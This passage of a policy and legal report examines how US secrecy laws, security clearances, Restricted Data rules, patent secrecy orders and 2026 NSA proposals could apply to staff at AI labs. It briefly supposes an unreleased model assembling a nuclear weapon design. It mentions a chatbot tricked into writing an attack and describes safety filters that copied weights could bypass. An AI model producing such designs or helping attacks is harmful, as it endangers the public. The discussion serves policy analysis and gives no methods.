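Critics reply that the program is voluntary only on paper. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that the NSA applies its label using a secret test that the developer cannot contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), one critic of the unpublished framework calls it a licensing regime.

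Officials have encouraged this suspicion. In October, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. The safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, and includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The government also has stronger tools, and in June it used export controls against Anthropic.

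The schemes seem unlikely to become compulsory soon. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that voluntary review is the most a president can impose without Congress, because existing national security statutes offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model (SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*). Forcing its employees to submit to investigation would be harder still. There is also a loose precedent in the voluntary safety-testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from the leading labs in 2023. Three years later, the federal scheme is still voluntary.

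The pressure also varies widely from lab to lab. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies do not mention staff vetting, but a vendor with a large Pentagon contract may not want to risk officials reading them broadly. The test lab has no contract to lose. By declining, it would give up some threat intelligence and perhaps a place among the trusted partners, and its managers could reasonably decide to do without both.

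So far, labs face pressure to share models and report incidents, but nobody has publicly required staff vetting in exchange for anything. An agency could impose such a condition without new law, for example by sharing its best intelligence on the theft of model weights only with labs that let it check everyone with access to the weights. Many labs would probably accept. Their employees would then face a government check that no statute requires and that they could refuse only by giving up their access or their job.

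## Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies without a lab's agreement, even if the lab has turned down classified contracts and offers to clear its staff. The Act makes a subject secret, so a physicist with no government ties can create classified information by solving a problem in that subject. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Act alongside patent secrecy and export controls as a way for the federal government to control technical information that private people produce. Of the three, only the Act has its own clearance system.

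### What the Act covers

The Act calls its secret category Restricted Data. The current federal rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define it as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. designing, making or using nuclear weapons;
2. producing special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. using that material to produce energy.

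Data stay in the category until the Energy Department, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, declassifies them or agrees with another agency to move them to a different category. The definition is not limited to data that the government owns or paid for.

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced how the definition became so broad in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the original 1946 Act separated basic science, which anyone could publish, from related technical information, which a new commission could restrict. During his committee's hearings, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The committee dropped the distinction and settled on "all data". That definition fit the circumstances, since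 almost everything anyone in America knew about building a bomb was already inside a secret government project.

It was less clear whether the definition also covered private research. Attorney General Tom Clark thought in 1947 that it did, but suggested adding words such as "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt. Congress did not add them, even when it rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power.

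Under Section 145 of the Act, nobody may see Restricted Data until federal investigators have looked into their background and the department has found that their access will not endanger national security. Contractors and licensees must promise in writing not to give uninvestigated people access to the data. The agency's leadership can waive an investigation only if doing so is clearly consistent with the national interest.

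The Energy Department grants Q clearances, which cover Restricted Data up to Top Secret, and L clearances, which cover Restricted Data only at the Confidential level and ordinary classified information up to Secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access to matter classified as National Security Information and Restricted Data* uses the same letters for staff at the civilian sites it licenses, but its Q clearance only goes up to Secret. Most power-plant workers need neither clearance because they never see classified information. They undergo checks under other rules instead.

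Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) lists the requirements for people with these clearances: proof of citizenship, initial and random drug tests, credit reporting, notice of all foreign travel (including holidays), and a new investigation every five years on top of continuous vetting. The laboratory may not use clearances to judge whether someone is fit for a job or, as in the contractor program, to build a pool of cleared staff.

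### Permits for companies with no government customer

A company without a government contract can ask for access to Restricted Data. For example, a reactor designer that thinks classified fuel research would help it can apply to the Energy Department under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976). It must list the citizenship of its directors and principal officers and explain what it would do with the data. A potential use in its business is enough for most Confidential data, but for Secret data it must show a need tied to particular projects.

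Each employee who will see the data needs her own clearance in addition to the company's permit. The department processes each clearance and charges the company for it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to Restricted Data*, the company must also decide that each one of these employees needs the data for her work. Permits normally last two years, and the company can renew them.

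The company's own business need starts the process, unlike in the contractor program. Permits never cover weapon design or anything Top Secret. The company and its cleared employees give up any claim to compensation if the government later puts a secrecy order on an invention that results from the data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, classification and marking of classified information*, the company must classify any new Restricted Data it produces.

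The test lab could use this route if, for example, it wanted to sell an AI tool for designing reactors and ten of its researchers, all citizens, needed Confidential data to build it. The department could clear those ten at the lab's expense, but they make up less than 2 per cent of the 600 people with access to weights or unreleased models. As with the small classified contract, a model trained on the data would itself be classified, so the other 590 could not work on it without clearances of their own.

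### Private centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. When several American companies wanted to start work on the process in 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission had reason to worry, because a centrifuge plant could be small enough to hide. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012) quotes a Union Carbide report concluding that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small clandestine plant.

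But people abroad already knew how to build centrifuges. Gernot Zippe, who had built one for the Soviet Union, worked for the Commission from 1958, then went home to Germany and joined Degussa, which was making experimental machines (Time's *Atoms at Retail*). Shutting American firms out would have left the market to the Europeans.

The Commission chose to bring the companies into its permit system. They could see the government's centrifuge research if they followed its security rules, gave it their technical results and licensed their inventions to it. The Commission's staff then noticed that a company that did not want the government's data could do without a permit and escape these conditions. In April 1961 the Commission applied the conditions to centrifuge work whether or not the company wanted government data. That provision is still in the permit rules for uranium enrichment, which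 also require quarterly reports, inspections and, for the more detailed category of data, a $25,000 fee.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors were well ahead of private firms in centrifuge work. The Commission's staff proposed to cut those firms off from government centrifuge data while controlling anything the firms discovered themselves. The draft regulation stated openly, for the first time, that a person with no connection to the government could generate Restricted Data.

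Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer who reviewed the proposal in 1965, doubted that the Act allowed this. Section 145 requires promises only from contractors and licensees, so he inferred that the Commission had no power over anyone else. He also thought Congress would have announced such a drastic step. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". But he replied that Congress in 1946 had mainly wanted to protect the secret of the bomb, and that the information sections made sense only in light of that aim.

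Barrett interpreted the text more accurately, though Parks better described the mood in 1946. The Commission published its proposal in 1967 anyway. The New York City Bar Association called the statutory support fragile and observed that all other defence secrets are "born free" until an official classifies them. The Commission published a revised version that December but never adopted the regulation. That year it also stopped private centrifuge work, shutting out companies that had accepted the government's security rules to enter a new business. It did not invite industry back until the 1970s.

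### KMS Fusion

In laser fusion, lasers crush a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. The physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. Around 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who had held a classified Commission contract, was consulting for KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to generate power from laser fusion. In an oral history at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he recalled that after the company's chief executive, Keeve Siegel, understood what they had found, Brueckner went to the Commission's headquarters and told its Director of Classification about it. The Commission eventually let the company continue.

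Brueckner's patent case shows how the Commission's control could burden an inventor. He applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970, and the application counted as Restricted Data from the day he filed it. A secrecy order followed in October and lasted four years. The patent office then refused the patent because the Act forbids patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons. Brueckner appealed with the Energy Department's support and won in June 1980, almost ten years after applying.

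An inventor in this position could ask a federal board for money. By 1980 the board had considered 40 applications, two of which involved patent secrecy orders. It found no merit in one of those two, and the other ended in a $120,000 settlement that gave the government all rights to the invention.

In 1974, KMS researchers reported fusion reactions from a laser-crushed pellet. Siegel died the next year after collapsing while testifying to Congress, and the company came to depend on Energy Department contracts. It is uncertain how hard the Commission had pressed KMS. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the department's classification office, told FAS that he remembered some of the KMS technology being classified, but he called one popular account of the case "inaccurate in many ways".

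Parts of the government's laser-fusion research stayed classified until the 1990s, when the Department of Energy released some of them. By then the secrecy had lost much of its purpose. Foreign researchers had published work that in many cases duplicated the American results, according to Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program*.

### SILEX

SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation, enriches uranium with lasers. Australian scientists developed it in 1992 (Aftergood, 2007, *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*), and a private company owned it. In June 2001, the US Energy Department declared details of the technology Restricted Data. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it (Secrecy News, 2001).

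The owners had good reasons to cooperate, since they needed American partners and, eventually, an American licence. An agreement between the two governments also allowed work to continue in Australia under Australian security rules. In the United States, engineers needed a clearance to see the classified details. FAS reported that in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over the objections of arms control groups. The company never built the plant.

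The department classified SILEX under a rule it adopted in 1998 after public interest groups attacked the idea of secret private research. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly but need not give details. The department's general criteria include whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and what it could contribute to public debate and economic growth. As with ordinary classification, information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

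The rule weakens secrecy from creation but does not end it. New information that fits the definition still counts as classified until an official decides otherwise, so a private inventor may spend months not knowing whether her work is secret. Formal decisions seem to be rare. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of the classification office, could recall offhand only one other case like SILEX, also in laser enrichment. But he told FAS that the department had a long history of approaching private researchers whose work worried it. Private researchers are probably more likely to get an informal call from a federal official than a formal decision.

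These safeguards exist only in regulations. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the department's rules on access permits, the protection of Restricted Data and nuclear classification to expire after five years unless renewed. The department withdrew the measure in July after critical comments, but an identical proposal is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the rules lapsed, the permit procedure and the requirement for the Secretary's signature would disappear, though the statutory definition of Restricted Data would remain.

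In all three cases the company wanted data, permission or a licence that only the government could give. None of the cases required a court to decide whether the Act binds a private researcher who, like the test lab, would want nothing from the government.

### A model that assembles a weapon design

Most AI research is nowhere near the Act. The rules presume that mathematics and other basic science are unclassified, and a better way to train a chatbot does not concern nuclear weapons. What the finished model can write is another matter. Suppose an employee asks one of the test lab's unreleased models how to design a bomb, and it combines hundreds of declassified reports, physics papers and amateur histories into a detailed and largely correct design. The argument that this answer is Restricted Data runs as follows:

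1. The answer is data concerning the design of nuclear weapons.
2. The Act covers such data whoever produces them.
3. Nobody has declassified this particular combination.
4. The answer is therefore Restricted Data.

The first premise is secure even though software wrote the text, because the definition does not require a human author. Barrett disputed the second premise, and no court has settled it for a case like this.

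The third premise is the hardest to judge because all the source information was public. The rules allow classification by compilation, in which separately harmless facts become secret when combined. The government relied on a similar idea in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb. In a wartime case, however, an appeals court held in 1945 that openly available information could not support the espionage conviction of a man named Heine. He had condensed American magazines, catalogues and trade-fair conversations about aircraft into reports for Germany. The House Committee on Government Operations found that courts had decided such questions case by case. The Energy Department would probably treat an accurate, detailed design as Restricted Data and ignore a summary that any physics student could write.

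The consequences would be much larger if the secrecy extended to the weights. The rules define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If an ordinary question can get the model to produce the design, a lawyer could argue that the file containing the weights reveals it. The 240 non-citizens would then lose access to the model, and the 360 citizens would need Q clearances to regain it. Retraining the model until it no longer produced the design would be much cheaper, and the department would have good reason to accept that solution.

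The lab has no general duty to check whether its model can produce Restricted Data. Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that merely possessing such data was not a crime, and that they could not require private researchers without access to government data to submit work for review. Releasing the model would be riskier, because the Atomic Energy Act punishes anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The government can also ask a court to block disclosure. A lab that had seen its model produce a working design would find it hard to claim ignorance.

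Even without a contract, the test lab could have to disclose an invention to the government. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or report the invention to the Energy Department within six months. If the lab's model devised a better way to separate uranium isotopes, the lab would have to tell the government, and the Secretary could then classify the method, as in the SILEX case. This is a more plausible route into the system for an AI company than a bomb design, because enrichment is a commercial technology that a lab might well want to improve.

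### The people who test the model

Suppose some of the lab's researchers, none of whom has a clearance, check whether new models give dangerous nuclear advice. To grade an answer properly, they would have to know the correct one, which the government is not allowed to show them. Hiring a consultant with a Q clearance does not solve this. The classification rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on suspected secrets in published sources, because an expert's confirmation would tell readers which rumours are true. The consultant is therefore probably also forbidden to tell uncleared colleagues whether a model's answers are right.

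Government experts can do the grading instead. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting, using its own experts, who knew the answers. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter, built with the agency, that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones such as homework questions. The filter was right 96 per cent of the time in early tests. The agency's list of warning signs was sensitive but unclassified, so engineers without clearances could build the filter.

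The test lab could agree to the same arrangement without clearing anyone. If its three testers wanted to know exactly what the model had got right, they would need Q clearances. Access permits exclude weapon design, so the department would have to sponsor the testers through a contract or an invitation. The Act would then lead to the vetting of three people out of 600, and only because the lab had asked to see the results.

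### Could a statute make AI research secret from creation?

Because the Atomic Energy Act does not cover ordinary AI research, a government would need a new law to treat AI the way the Act treats nuclear information. The nuclear cases show that the statute would have to state that it covers private work, as Clark advised in 1947. It would also have to give officials express power to investigate people who have no contract or licence, the power that Barrett could not find. The Constitution may or may not allow such a law. The hardest part of the drafting would be defining what is secret.

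A law could cover all data concerning the training of advanced AI models. This would have the same problem as the McMahon Act, because the mathematics used to train a frontier model is also used to train a spam filter. University courses teach much of it, and a graduate student who found a faster way to train a small medical model might commit an offence by publishing it. Narrowing the law to methods "useful for advanced models" would not help her, because nobody can be sure in advance which methods will still work at larger scale. The law would also not cover much of what makes a lab successful, such as its computing power and its staff's experience, and it would not bind foreign researchers, who could find and publish the same methods.

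Rivals can learn from a sudden stop in publication. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading physicists had disappeared from Western physics journals. He concluded that the Americans had made nuclear research secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. AI labs already publish less than they used to, so a sudden stop would reveal less, but a legal ban on publishing would still show rivals which topics the government thought worth hiding.

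Model weights are easier to define because they are files. A law could cover the weights of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and officials could count the files and list the people able to copy them. But a company that sells access to its model runs copies in many data centres, some of them abroad, and technicians at each site might need clearances. As training became more efficient, equally capable models would fall below a fixed threshold, while older and harmless ones stayed secret. The law would not protect the training method, and a competitor can also train its own model on the answers of one that it cannot copy.

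**Capabilities.** A law could instead cover any information showing how to make a model do something dangerous, such as breaking into a power grid. This option is closest to the harm that officials fear, and it would leave most research alone. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so the discovery itself would create the secret, and a customer might be the one to make it. A security researcher who found that a public chatbot could be tricked into writing an attack would hold a state secret, and warning other users could be a crime. Labs would also have a reason to test less, since testing could create new secrets.

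Of these, weights are the best candidate, mainly because a judge and a security officer could agree on what the word means. The law would still need a process for declassifying information. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of documents, almost all classified by default, and took more than a year to release a substantial amount of information. An AI lab whose models draft reports all day could produce a similar backlog in weeks.

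A statute modelled on the 1998 rule would avoid much of this. A named senior official would designate particular models, in writing and with public notice, and everything else would stay open. But secrecy would begin only when the official designated a model, so the statute would lose the main advantage of the nuclear system, which is that nothing can lawfully be released before an official has reviewed it. A temporary ban on sharing a model's weights while the official decides would recover some of that advantage.

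Designating the next model would still have drastic effects at the test lab. If the law copied section 145, none of the 600 staff could work with the weights until their background investigations were complete. The 360 citizens would probably wait months, and the 240 non-citizens would be excluded unless Congress wrote an exception for them. Congress did not face this problem in 1946 because the people who knew the secrets had already been working for the government under wartime security. An AI statute would have to include a transition period in which uncleared staff kept their access, and during that period it would protect the weights little better than the lab does now.

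## Secrecy orders and the dispute over AI cryptography research

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the main US statute, outside nuclear work, that lets officials order private individuals to keep their own ideas secret. It applies to inventions described in patent applications. Some of the best-known people it has been used against worked on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In December 2026, cryptography also became the first area of AI research in which officials were reported to be considering a clearance requirement.

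### How a secrecy order works

A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and the patent office normally publishes the description. In wartime this could help an enemy, so Congress allowed temporary secrecy orders in both world wars. By 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the remaining wartime orders and released the inventions. Congress instead made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

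Patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified. The 1971 list is readable and includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats, but the later versions that the government released were almost entirely blacked out. If an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the defence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the office must issue a secrecy order if one of those agencies concludes that publication would be detrimental to national security.

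Unlike ordinary classification, a secrecy order can cover information the government does not own or control. The standard is lower for an invention in which the government has a property interest, because publication only has to be something that "might" be detrimental.

A secrecy order blocks the patent and forbids anyone who knows of the order from disclosing the invention without permission. The US Patent and Trademark Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists three types of order. The mildest aims to prevent unlawful exports and leaves the applicant fairly free to use the technical data within the United States. A stricter type requires the applicant to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. A general order covers all other cases.

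A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the agency that requested it can renew it annually without limit. Orders issued during a war or a declared national emergency stay in effect until it ends and for a further period afterward.

An inventor who needs to tell a manufacturer or a new colleague about the invention can petition for a permit to do so. The patent office passes the petition to the defence agency, which decides. Under patent rules, the petition should state any clearance the proposed recipient holds, so clearances can matter even though the Act does not require them. The inventor can also ask the office to lift the order and appeal a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce, but she may not know why the agency wanted secrecy.

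Anyone who knowingly breaks a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, and can also lose the patent and any claim against the government. Inventors can't lawfully avoid an order by filing abroad first, because anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply for a foreign patent before filing in the country or within six months afterwards.

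The government owes the inventor compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order, but she can claim it only once the patent office has found that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. The agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair and leave her to sue for the rest. Much of her evidence would be secret, but in *Halpern v. United States* (1958) a federal appeals court accepted that a judge could hear such a claim in private if this carried no substantial risk of a leak. Nestor nevertheless endorses a 1980 congressional finding that the right to compensation is "more illusory than real".

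Most orders concern work by or for the government. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, collects the patent office's figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, its only ones in the five years. The only figures for fiscal 2025 come from a weaker source, the video transcript *Your patent sucks*, in which the speaker counts 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

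Few of these inventions seem to reach the market. FAS reported that when the patent office lifted some orders in 2018, it had no record that any of the released inventions had later received a patent.

### Why the test lab can avoid an order

Suppose 15 of the test lab's researchers, six of them non-citizens, invent a way to train models to find flaws in encryption software. The lab applies for a patent, and the NSA asks for the type of secrecy order that treats the invention as classified. Under the order, the 15 researchers must keep the method secret, and the lab needs permission to share it with anyone new. The six non-citizens could be shut out of further work on their own invention because they normally cannot get clearances.

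The government would have restricted 15 of the 600 people with access to weights or unreleased models, and it would not have investigated any of them. It might look into the people the lab names in petitions, but the Act does not set up background checks.

The lab can prevent all this by not applying for a patent. Outsiders cannot easily tell how a company trained its model, so the lab can protect the method as a trade secret. It gives up the right to stop a rival who discovers the same method independently, but AI labs often accept this anyway. A mathematical flaw in a cipher is also unlikely to qualify for a patent on its own, and nobody would try to patent a file of weights.

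An order under the Act also cannot recall a published paper, and US patent law lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply for a patent. Technical publications, manuals and software outside a patent application fall under export law instead, according to a 1991 article hosted by FAS.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

The NSA makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries. Until the mid-1970s it had little competition at home. Then university researchers published public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key, and businesses began to want their own encryption.

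George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order under which he could go to prison for discussing the device. He and the university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who had designed a cheap telephone scrambler with three partners, also received a secrecy order that April. He and his partners had no university to support them, and the government did not lift their order until October.

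Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, later treated the order against Davida as a bureaucratic mistake, since much of the material was already public. He was more willing to defend the order against Nicolai as a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that was already out of date. Neither case produced a court ruling on whether the Act could lawfully silence private cryptographers.

The orders had also shown that the Act did not cover a professor who published a paper without applying for a patent, and Inman wanted some way to see such papers first. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, convened a group of academics to discuss the problem with the NSA. The group considered a compulsory system backed by law but in 1981 recommended a voluntary one, in which authors could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to reject any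 changes it suggested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

Some researchers took part, but the scheme did not slow the field. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to hold back a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and it soon spread to thousands of computers.

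Secrecy orders also failed to contain ideas already in circulation. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity that three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, had already presented abroad. The office withdrew the order within days.

The dispute then moved to products. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required licences to export it. In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt calls while government agencies held spare keys. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export limits on encryption,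 partly because of industry pressure and lawsuits over whether code is speech.

### The 2026 pauses

Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods that rely on different problems, and organizations are gradually replacing the old methods. AI made the old problems look less safe to rely on before any such quantum computer existed.

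In private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and finish it.

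According to people familiar with the request, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 2 December, the agency and several technology companies warned publicly that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately.

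OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They judged that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat. They also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause.

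The following day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three rules and had already shared its proposals with AI companies (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The first would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The second would limit commercial users' ability to use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The third would give the NSA a first look at significant findings.

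Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused their work at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. Their accounts match VandeHei's on the main points, although he was unsure whether every lab had complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

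The biggest unanswered questions are legal. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant the proposals to become formal requirements, how the government would impose or enforce them, which agency would police them, or how many people they would cover. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, found no answers the next day.

### Would clearances help?

The government's first argument is about the damage a leak could do. A flaw in a common encryption method would expose banks, hospitals and government offices at once, and replacing the method takes years. Foreign states are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Labs largely oversee their own security, and a researcher who takes a working attack to a rival state could do great harm without stealing any model weights.

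Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports a government role. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. He considers encryption a special case. His support matters because his company would bear some of the burden. However, he did not endorse any particular rule in those remarks, and a lab with large government contracts has reasons to agree with the government.

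Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also doubts whether the NSA should be in charge, since it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The best evidence for this suspicion comes from Castro, who writes that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that NIST withdrew the algorithm after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

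Castro, who writes for a technology policy think tank, adds that researchers have to look for weaknesses before anyone can fix them. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts made similar objections on 7 December. The labs' joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

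The benefit of secrecy depends largely on how soon someone else will find the same flaws. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, strict secrecy might delay a rival by a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, and many organizations will take longer. A delay of a few months would still be useful, but it justifies keeping the methods secret, which the two labs already do, more than stopping the research. A long pause could leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first.

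Clearances could reduce the narrower danger that an insider will leak or sell a finding, but they would exclude many of the people doing the work. One of the sources told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and lose the right to read them. AI companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to Americans. An excluded researcher would still remember her findings and could take a job abroad.

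Suppose 30 of the 600 people at the test lab with access to weights or unreleased models do cryptography research, and 12 of those 30 are non-citizens. Under the NSA's reported proposal, the 18 citizens could apply for clearances and the 12 non-citizens would have to stop their cryptography research. Limited access authorizations would help few of the non-citizens, because NSA material on code-breaking is often classified above Secret.

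The other 570 people create a bigger problem for the proposal. If an unreleased model can find flaws in encryption, any of them could ask it to, whatever their job title. The lab would have to clear everyone who can use the model or block such requests from uncleared staff. Blocking looks far cheaper, and the labs' joint statement says they are adding safeguards to internal models for this purpose. But someone who can copy the weights could remove the safeguards, so the lab would also need to tighten control of those files.

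### What could give the rules legal force?

A secrecy order would require a patent application, which the labs have little reason to file because they have found mathematical weaknesses and are withholding their methods. An order would not require clearances or give the NSA a first look at anything outside the application.

The executive order on classification allows officials to classify information about cryptology, but only if the government owns, produces or controls it. The NSA could meet that condition by commissioning the research. It could also share classified knowledge with a lab's team, and officials could then classify results that incorporated it. The researchers could get clearances through existing procedures. The request for a small team that coordinates with the agency suggests this approach, which needs the lab's consent but no new law.

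The government could make a stronger claim under section 798 of the federal criminal code, a 1950 law against disclosing classified information about the codes and cryptographic systems of the United States or foreign governments. The law defines classified information as information that an agency has designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons, and the definition does not mention ownership. Federal agencies use the same public algorithms as everyone else, so an official could designate a lab's finding about one of them and argue that telling an uncleared colleague was a crime.

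This would stretch the law a long way. A court would have to accept that a weakness in a public algorithm is information about a government system, even when a private mathematician found it without government help, and that an agency can restrict information the executive order does not let it classify. The known prosecutions under section 798 involve people who learned secrets through government work. A first prosecution of this kind would be hard, but a warning letter citing the law might be enough to frighten a lab's lawyers.

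Under export controls, the Commerce Department could require a licence before a lab shares certain cryptographic technology with foreign persons, including those on its staff. The department would have to write a rule covering the technology and address the usual exemption for published research. The requirement would restrict visa holders without making citizens get clearances.

Contracts and informal pressure may achieve more than any of these. Agencies that buy from Google or OpenAI could write a clearance requirement or a right to see results first into their agreements. Officials could also ask to see code-breaking results during the voluntary pre-release review. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, the test lab may comply because it fears a delay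 to its next release, even though no public rule would punish it for continuing its research.

Emergency powers would need a presidential finding, and it is doubtful that they cover domestic mathematics. Congress could settle the matter with a statute covering, for instance, practical attacks on any method in a published list of federal standards. Because it could name the algorithms, this statute would be easier to write than a law making AI research secret from its creation. A lab that found such an attack would have to report it quickly and keep the details secret until the main affected systems had changed. The 12 non-citizens at the test lab could keep working under the same duty of secrecy as everyone else.

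Such a law would let the NSA see findings first without giving anyone a security clearance. But an agency that could exploit a flaw would have a reason to prolong the secrecy. Congress could set a deadline and let a body outside the NSA decide on extensions.

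## Background checks required by hazard law

A laboratory technician who works with anthrax must pass a federal background check, even if her employer is a private company and she never sees a classified document. Congress requires the check because of what she could do with the anthrax. Similar laws cover nuclear power plants and ports, and one covered chemical plants until 2023. These laws apply whether or not the employer wants classified information or government contracts, and they exclude far fewer non-citizens than the clearance system does.

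### Nuclear power plants

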